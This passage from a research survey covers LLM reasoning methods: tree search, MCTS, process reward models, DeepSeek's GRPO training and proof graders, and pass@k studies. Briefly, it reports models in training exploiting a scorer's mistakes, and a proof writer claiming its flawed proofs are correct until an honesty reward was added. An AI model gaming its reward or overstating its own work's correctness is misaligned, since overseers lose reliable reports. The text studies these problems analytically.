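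The third test used the depth-first version on 20 small crosswords. It got 60% of the words right and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles, while single chains got 15.6% of the words and almost never completed a puzzle. Without backtracking, the search got only 20% of the words right. Pruning also helped on average, but it was sometimes wrong. GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda" and gave up on positions that contained it. Without pruning, the search came across correct solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed.

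Tree search took many more model calls than a single chain. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) counts an average of 109 calls for each Game of 24 puzzle and more than 200 for each crossword. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 280 calls for each Game of 24 puzzle, with four calls for each of about 70 partial solutions. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.74 per puzzle for the tree and $0.47 for 100 independent chains. The tree cost more even though the model wrote slightly less text, because the model had to reread the instructions and the partial solution at every call.

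The Game of 24 is also a very small search problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,152 possible paths for a puzzle of this kind with four numbers. An ordinary program can try them all almost instantly. The gains from tree search are smaller where a single chain already does well. Sel and colleagues list GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems as 86% with a single chain and 90% with a tree.

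### Monte Carlo tree search

Keeping only the best b partial solutions permanently discards a good one if it gets a single unlucky score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch and revises its estimate of each as new scores arrive. A program repeats four phases until its budget runs out. In selection, it starts at the problem and moves down the tree, choosing one step at a time, until it reaches a partial solution with no extensions yet. In expansion, the model proposes next steps from there. In evaluation, the model usually continues from a new step to a final answer, and a verifier scores the result. In backup, the program adds the score to the record of every step on the path.

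The selection rule has to balance steps that have worked well against steps that it has hardly tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common version, which picks the step a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here s is the partial solution and Q(s, a) is the average score of earlier attempts through step a. The model's own probability for the step is π(a | s), N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to s and to the step, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose the program has visited s 16 times, c is 1, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure:

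| Step | Model's probability | Visits | Successes | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The program tries C next, although the model rated it the least likely step. If the attempt fails, C's total drops to 0.41 and the program visits A next. If it succeeds, C's total rises to 1.41 and the program keeps exploring from C. C stays in the tree even after a failure, and its exploration term slowly grows again as the program visits the other steps.

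The evaluation phase is the hardest to carry out on an open problem. *PROPA* (2025) uses MCTS to produce step rewards for training, and it scores completions against the known answer. An open problem has no known answer, so the score has to come from a trained model or from a proof checker, as in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for Lean proofs.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, trained a model to supply the scores. Its training target for a partial solution starts at v₀ = 0 and changes with each step:

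v_k = v_{k−1} ± (1 − v_{k−1}) / (m_k + 1),

with a plus for a sound step and a minus for a wrong one, and never below zero. The number m_k is how many steps remain. In a correct three-step solution the values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps still remain and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The score therefore reflects progress as well as correctness, and the program can use it without finishing every solution.

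On MATH, the search eventually reached 48.5%, compared with 42.5% for a majority vote using the same number of tokens. The search had not consistently beaten the vote after the first round of training, so much of its advantage depended on improving the scorer. On SciBench, a set of college science questions, the search raised the average score of GLM4, a large model, from 12.7% to 16.8%. The average score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose only from 2.2% to 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models may write individual steps too poorly for a complex search to help.

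In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH by combining MCTS with a process reward model that learned from comparisons between steps. The model wrote each step in words and in Python, and according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), running the code checked the step. The team ran four rounds of search on 747,000 problems and retrained both models on the millions of solutions this produced. The 31-point gain therefore comes from both search at test time and training on earlier searches.

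### When a tree beats independent attempts

Suppose a solution takes ten decisions, each with five plausible options, only one of which is right. Random guessing would succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts. A scorer that always identified the right option would find the solution with 50 judgments, five for each decision. A scorer that picked the right option 80% of the time would get all ten right in about 11% of attempts, which is still far better than guessing. But if the scores carry no information, searching a tree is no better than guessing and uses more computation.

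In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi found that, on real solutions, the correlation between a PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less informative on benchmarks unlike the PRM's training data. Tree search saves the most work by pruning early, but that is when the scores are less reliable, especially on unfamiliar problems.

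The search also needs the right step to be among those the model proposes. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31% when the models swapped roles. In a research proof, the next step could be to apply any of thousands of known theorems, or to introduce a definition that nobody has written down.

Finally, the search must be able to recover from mistakes, including those that show only later. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tests a small language model at points where it tends to go wrong. Continuing from such a point gave a correct result 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. In many cases the trouble began several tokens before the visible mistake, so retrying only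 the last step would not have fixed it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that backtracking can stop a scorer's errors from multiplying over a long solution, with computation that grows with roughly the square of the solution's length.

Existing programs often recover badly. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared an MCTS program with one that permanently merges branches whose text looks similar. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of MATH problems, MCTS produced no answer on 74% of them with 3,000 tokens per problem, and on 31% with 10,000. The merging program answered sooner, but it used only about 2,000 tokens no matter how many were available. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and its accuracy was 24%.

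### Comparisons at equal cost

A tree should do better than independent attempts that use the same computation, and on ordinary mathematics benchmarks it often doesn't. Cinquin and colleagues compared several searches on 23 benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its PRM:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, chosen by the PRM's final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search (keeps the 4 best partial solutions) | 71.9% |
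| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search (always extends the highest-scoring partial solution) | 46.0% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS are not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens, so an equal token budget would have favored best-of-8. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a better method of choosing among complete solutions could have raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points without tree search. The experiment covers only one model and one PRM, and a better scorer might change how the methods rank.

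Some newer search methods do beat sampling at the same budget. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a version of MCTS that explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing solutions as its tokens run out. It beat strong sampling methods on mathematics at fixed token budgets, but another tree method in the same test lost to repeated sampling. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) fixes a problem MCTS had with larger budgets by changing how it divides the budget among options. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K rises as the budget grows.

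Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison using eight open models and more than 30 billion tokens. Widening a beam search left accuracy flat or lowered it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For DeepSeek's R1 and the similar QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two candidates. But this search had no step scorer and ranked candidates by the probability the model assigned to their text. The result is therefore evidence against using the model's own probabilities as a guide, but it is only weak evidence about tree search with a good verifier.

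Published scores can't settle which search algorithm is best. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) concluded that results on GSM8K and MATH could not be put on a common scale of computation, because the original papers left out the computation used by their verifiers and had different budgets. Among published scores, MCTS methods such as rStar-Math look best. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, notes evidence that plain best-first search can compete with more complex methods given enough computation. But best-first search did badly in the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues, so the scorer and the budget probably matter more than the choice of search algorithm.

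### Search inside one chain of thought

A model can also search within its own text by trying an idea, writing that it fails, and returning to an earlier point. Everything it has tried stays in the text, so later attempts can draw on earlier failures. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from the current state of the reasoning to an earlier one.

Sel and colleagues got GPT-4 to do this by showing it five worked examples that included the abandoned attempts. It then solved 71% of the Game of 24 puzzles in a single call, compared with 69% for the external tree by their count, so a model could do without the external program, at least for this puzzle. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 examples. Its success rate rose from 3% to 12% when the examples were ordinary solutions, and to 63% when they were written-out searches.

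The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 write much longer chains of thought, and developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning. A reward for the right answer reinforces the whole chain, including any passage where the model identified a mistake and backtracked. Developers don't have to label steps or build a tree. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training only on examples of backtracking has weak effects, which subsequent reinforcement learning strengthens considerably.

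Qin and colleagues tested whether backtracking in one chain is better than making independent attempts with the same amount of computation. They trained small models from scratch, some on complete records of a depth-first search and others only on correct solutions. Independent attempts did better on number puzzles like the Game of 24, while backtracking did better on hard Sudoku grids. The backtracking model had copied the inefficient search in its training data, writing out steps it could have skipped. A version trained on shortened records roughly matched independent attempts on the number puzzles. Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking models find new, better strategies. It made the other models more accurate on a single attempt but less effective over many attempts.

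There is good evidence that models learn to reject and revisit ideas, but it is less clear that they do so systematically. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) found skipped options, repeated attempts and returns to the wrong point in models' written chains of reasoning. On a Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried a combination that makes 19 before it gave a correct answer. QwQ-32B repeated a loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

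They also calculate why such lapses are easy to miss. If a model has a probability q of not skipping a needed branch at each decision, its chance of finding at least one of m solutions at depth d is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and five solutions, the chance is 99% at depth 10 but 34% at depth 50. A model could look almost perfect on short problems and still miss most solutions to long ones. The models in this study date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the calculation applies to any model that sometimes skips a branch. A long, unsuccessful chain is therefore weak evidence that a problem has no solution of the kind the model was searching for.

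More backtracking doesn't mean better search either. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that correct chains contain fewer backtracks than incorrect ones. This doesn't show that backtracking does harm, since models may backtrack more when their reasoning is already going wrong. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the opposite pattern in a model that reasons through internal states instead of written text. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. If models that write their reasoning also revise ideas internally, counting the backtracks in their text will miss part of the search.

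## DeepSeek's models: from rewarding answers to grading proofs

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that lets anyone download its models. Unlike most leading developers, it has published both training methods that worked and methods that failed. In January 2025 it described how it had trained a reasoning model, R1, by rewarding right answers, without step scores or tree search. In November 2025 it described a model that writes proofs, which it had trained using a trained grader instead of an answer key. This matters for open problems, which have no answer key.

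### How R1 learned from right answers

DeepSeek began with a base model of 671 billion parameters and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes 16 solutions to each question. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A separate reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.) Training then makes each solution more or less probable according to its advantage,

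A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, G is the number of solutions in the group, and std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Suppose a group of four solutions has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. A single correct solution in a group of 16 would have an advantage of about 3.87, so rare successes count for more. The advantage applies to the whole solution, including any mistakes and detours.

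An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. DeepSeek considers these predictions especially unreliable for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO avoids them by comparing finished solutions with each other.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although the training did not directly reward either habit. The released R1, which was also trained on written examples and general tasks, scored 79.8%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

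The base model's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped it. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. So the method doesn't depend on earlier exposure to reasoning models, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it adds new ability.

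R1's training set had 26,000 mathematics questions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

### When every attempt fails

If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the "dead zone". A problem can fall into it even if the model sometimes succeeds. All 16 attempts fail 85% of the time if each has a 1% chance of success, and 98% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance.

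This is common in practice. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74% of groups gave no signal when a one-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each programming task four times. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. Some of that correlation is inevitable because weaker models fail more often, so it doesn't show how much the lost signal slows learning. Failed groups may also make the model worse on hard problems. GRPO penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this penalty still applies when the advantages are zero.

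A model that always failed at an open problem would learn nothing from trying, even if a perfect judge marked each attempt right or wrong. It would have to learn the necessary skills from other problems, or from a reward that distinguishes between failures.

One way to get a signal is to make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a reference solution, just long enough for it to succeed at a chosen rate, and trains it on the rest. This requires a solution, so it can only prepare a model for open problems by training it on solved ones. Another way is to give partial credit. If four attempts get 0, 0, 1 and 3 marks out of 7, the average is 1, and training reinforces the last attempt although none solved the problem. *VeriGate* uses scores from a PRM, but only where the ordinary rewards are uninformative. For theorems, a grader can read and score each proof,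 as DeepSeek's later model does.

### Why step rewards and tree search failed for R1

DeepSeek tried both PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) while developing R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains why it gave them up. To use PRMs, DeepSeek had to define the steps in general reasoning and judge whether each was correct. Both were difficult, the second because labels from models might not be good enough and people couldn't label steps on a large scale. DeepSeek also concluded that a model in training will inevitably exploit a PRM's mistakes, and that retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates training. PRMs were good at choosing among finished solutions and could help guide a search, but their benefits in large-scale training were small relative to the computation and complexity they added.

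For MCTS, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps and guided the search with a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is. It then trained both models on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but then the search could get stuck on solutions that were better only than their neighbors. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors affected everything the search produced. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had improved because its value model got better from round to round, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this with text. MCTS could still improve answers at test time with a value model trained beforehand.

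DeepSeek says these failures do not imply that the methods can't work. Its account includes no accuracy figures for either method, so readers can't tell how close they came to working. R1 also had an unusually good alternative, because a program can compare a numerical answer with the known one using little compute and almost without error. A learned step scorer could easily make that reward less reliable. Repeated rounds of MCTS and retraining did work for the much smaller rStar-Math model.

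The objections to PRMs mostly disappear for formal proofs, because the steps are well defined and a proof checker evaluates them instead of a learned model. A Lean proof consists of tactics, commands that each carry out part of the argument, and Lean can report exactly where a proof fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes training that combines a reward for the complete proof with rewards for individual tactics. If a tactic fails, the later ones count as invalid too.

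DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence that a learned step scorer isn't worth the resources it takes in large-scale training on questions with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about proofs, which R1's training left out.

### A grader for proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give two reasons for not rewarding only final answers. A model can reach the right answer through faulty logic, and many theorems have no final answer to match. Models trained only on answers also tended to accept proofs, often even those with obvious flaws. The team thought that a model could learn to find flaws without a reference solution, as people do, and that this ability would be essential for open problems.

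They started with 17,503 competition problems, favoring those that ask for a proof. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap. The team then trained a grader to read a problem and a proof, describe any flaws and give a score. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

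1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, a grader that scores a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The experts therefore scored the grader's criticisms as well, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws are real and justify the score. The team multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a grader that invented a flaw could lose its entire reward.

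The proof writer trains on the grader's scores. At first, when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore required a self-assessment with every proof and used the reward

R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score) · (quality of the self-criticism).

The accuracy term is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores, and the last term comes from meta-verification. If the self-criticism gets full marks, the rewards are:

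| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A false claim of success always earns less than an honest admission of failure. This also reduces the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. If every proof fails but the model acknowledges this in only some of its self-assessments, the rewards differ and the model learns to judge its work better, though not to prove the theorem.

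As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader needs harder training examples. The team could produce these automatically because repeated grading catches more flaws and checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw. The grader writes many independent analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. It then trains a better grader on the newly labeled proofs and uses that grader to train a better writer.

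In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a rate of agreement. If the grader misses a flaw every time, the procedure gives the proof a label of 1, and the next grader learns from that label to accept the same flaw.

### Competition results and what produced them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 searches over complete proofs. It writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found flaws, and writes a revised proof from every pair. The cycle repeats until a proof passes all 64 analyses, up to a maximum of 16 times. This is similar to the tree searches that keep only the best partial solutions, except that each candidate is a complete proof and the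 analyses guide its revision.

Expert graders found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so these results are weaker evidence than a live entry would be.

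It is harder to tell which part of the method produced the results. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality of the grader's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of its scores unchanged. But the meta-verifier itself measured that quality, after the grader had been trained to score well on the same measure. Revision clearly helped, since average scores on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO rose substantially as the limit on sequential attempts went from one to eight. The proofs that the model rated highest also scored well above its average, so its self-assessments were informative. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high school league, the model's first drafts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject.

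DeepSeek's own grader scored both the first drafts and the revised proofs, and DeepSeek had trained its proof-writing model to satisfy graders of this kind. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini may therefore make the model look better than it is. Shao and colleagues also don't report results for a version trained without the reward for honest self-assessment, so that reward's contribution is unknown.

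### Whether grading a whole proof is process supervision

Process supervision in the strict sense gives separate credit to each step, as in OpenAI's PRM800K or the Lean method with rewards for tactics. DeepSeek's proof grader resembles this because it is instructed to go through the key steps, say whether each is accurate, and explain how any error affects the proof. However, it then gives a single score, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole proof. If a proof fails because of one bad lemma, training makes the good lemmas less probable too.

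Training the proof writer on whole-proof grades is still outcome supervision, but with a stricter requirement, a valid argument instead of a matching answer. The grader's training is closer to process supervision, because the meta-verifier rewards it for identifying real errors. During revision, the model receives criticism of particular steps as text to work from, but this criticism isn't used as a reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore supports the idea that judging the reasoning matters, but it isn't evidence that PRMs work, because the writer was trained without one.

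### Proof graders in 2026

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, made a similar method work with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning with marks out of 7. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and a smaller model applied it. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. Qu and colleagues call the marks outcome rewards, even though the marks include partial credit. Writing such a scheme depends on knowing how a proof goes, so for an open problem someone would have to guess the milestones.

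DeepSeek has since applied trained judges more widely. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer trains its V4 models with conventional reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model being trained also scores answers against rubrics, and it is trained to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train the specialist models that it then combines into the final one.

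*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, provides the most detailed evidence on graders. The team used DeepSeekMath-V2's reward without the part for self-assessment. Their system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold medal threshold, working entirely in prose with no proof checker. It therefore did well without the self-assessment reward, though the team did not test whether including it would have helped. The team trained only on problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Qu and colleagues also removed problems on which every attempt had failed. Both teams dealt with the lack of a training signal on such problems mainly by leaving them out.

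The NVIDIA system accepted a proof only if two specialist models each graded it eight times and gave it full marks every time. The team tested this rule and several others on 300 proofs, mostly difficult cases, and used a jury of three commercial models to decide which proofs were correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 grades | 31.6% | 22.8% |
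| First specialist, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Second specialist, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because a rejected proof can still be revised, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. But strictness can't remove errors that all the graders share. One accepted proof relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, yet all three NVIDIA models gave it full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, both the system's own graders and the outside jury estimated its score at about 32 points. The official score was 30, and the difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, for which the human graders gave one point each.

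Research proofs are longer and rely on less familiar material. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built two tests from real errors. One has 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. The other has 16 AI-written proofs from the First Proof project, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. They compared a model that reads the whole proof with a procedure that rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. On both tests, the modular check found more errors at a given rate of false alarms.

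An olympiad proof shows how separate modules help. An early lemma established that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later step used the lemma as if it had established that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader following the general argument can easily miss the change, but checking the step against the exact wording of the lemma exposes it.

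*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) makes the related point about First Proof that a proof can still look sound after one false claim if every later deduction is valid. Giving the model access to the literature won't necessarily help, because the false claim may not come from a misremembered paper. In Sun's small test, the model accepted proofs of this kind when it read them whole. Training a proof writer against a grader with this weakness would reward such proofs and make them more common.

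## The pass@k experiments: whether training adds ability the base model lacked

DeepSeek's R1 could learn only from problems that it sometimes solved. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already find in enough tries, which researchers call sharpening. Or training may extend a model's ability, so that it solves problems its base model would practically never solve. If training only sharpens, the base model could in principle have found every proof that the trained model produces, and the text the base model learned from sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

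### Counting success over many attempts

The usual test gives the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compares their pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. An estimate from exactly k attempts is noisy. Researchers therefore generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose one of ten attempts is right and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 126 of them leave out the right one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or one half.

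A trained model can win at k = 1 and lose at large k. Imagine a test with two problems. The trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01. If p is the chance of success per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts (k) | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
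| 1 | 45% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 82% |
| 256 | 50% | 96% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets eight attempts. This is because training made one of the two problems easy for the model but left it unable to solve the other.

### Base models that caught up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models trained with rewards for right answers to the same models before that training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school exercises to the AIME competition. They also tested programming and problems that include images. The largest k was usually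 128, 256 or 1,024.

The trained models were ahead at small k, and the base models typically caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

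The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it on held-out olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model with hundreds of attempts at a numerical question will sometimes guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer correctly without reasoning. The base model had a sound chain for five of the six remaining problems, and the trained model for four. Guessing explains little of the base models' success on these problems,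 though the AIME sample is tiny.

The stronger conclusion, that the base model is an upper bound, goes beyond the data. On a set of MATH problems, models trained with six different algorithms all scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 96.2%. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did. These differences are small, but they are inconsistent with a strict upper bound. The team also found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, raised success at every k they tested. The limit they describe is therefore specific to learning from a model's own attempts.

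### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the guessing objection further with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts by hand.

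One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On a stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon solved the problems correctly too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

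Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a sound chain reaches the right answer 90% of the time, an unsound one does so 20% of the time, and one chain in ten is sound. The average reward is 0.27. Sound chains average 0.63 above this and unsound ones 0.07 below, so training favors sound reasoning without checking any steps. However, the argument assumes that the model already produces some sound chains.

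The AIME results suggest that training extended what the model could do within a thousand tries, but they depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge, and models that grade proofs often miss errors. The results also conflict somewhat with the manual check by Yue and colleagues, who found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. That check used a smaller model and only a few AIME problems, so it can't settle the disagreement.

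### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. The training penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. ProRL periodically replaced that version with a more recent one, which helps the model keep exploring. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's ability expanded on tasks where the base model did poorly, notably certain puzzles.

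Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models again in *The Invisible Leash?* with far more attempts per question, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the benchmark. On a hard graph-coloring task, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time in one attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown.

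Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved in the allotted attempts, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. In mathematics it gained 9 and lost 62. Longer training evidently extended the model's reach in places, though some of the 48 gains may be problems that the base model solves very rarely. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts on average would go unsolved in 4,096 attempts about two times in three.

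### Tasks the base model never solved

Public benchmarks can't show whether a method was already in a model's training text. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a programming language for Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by their colored tapes. In one family of puzzles, a factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

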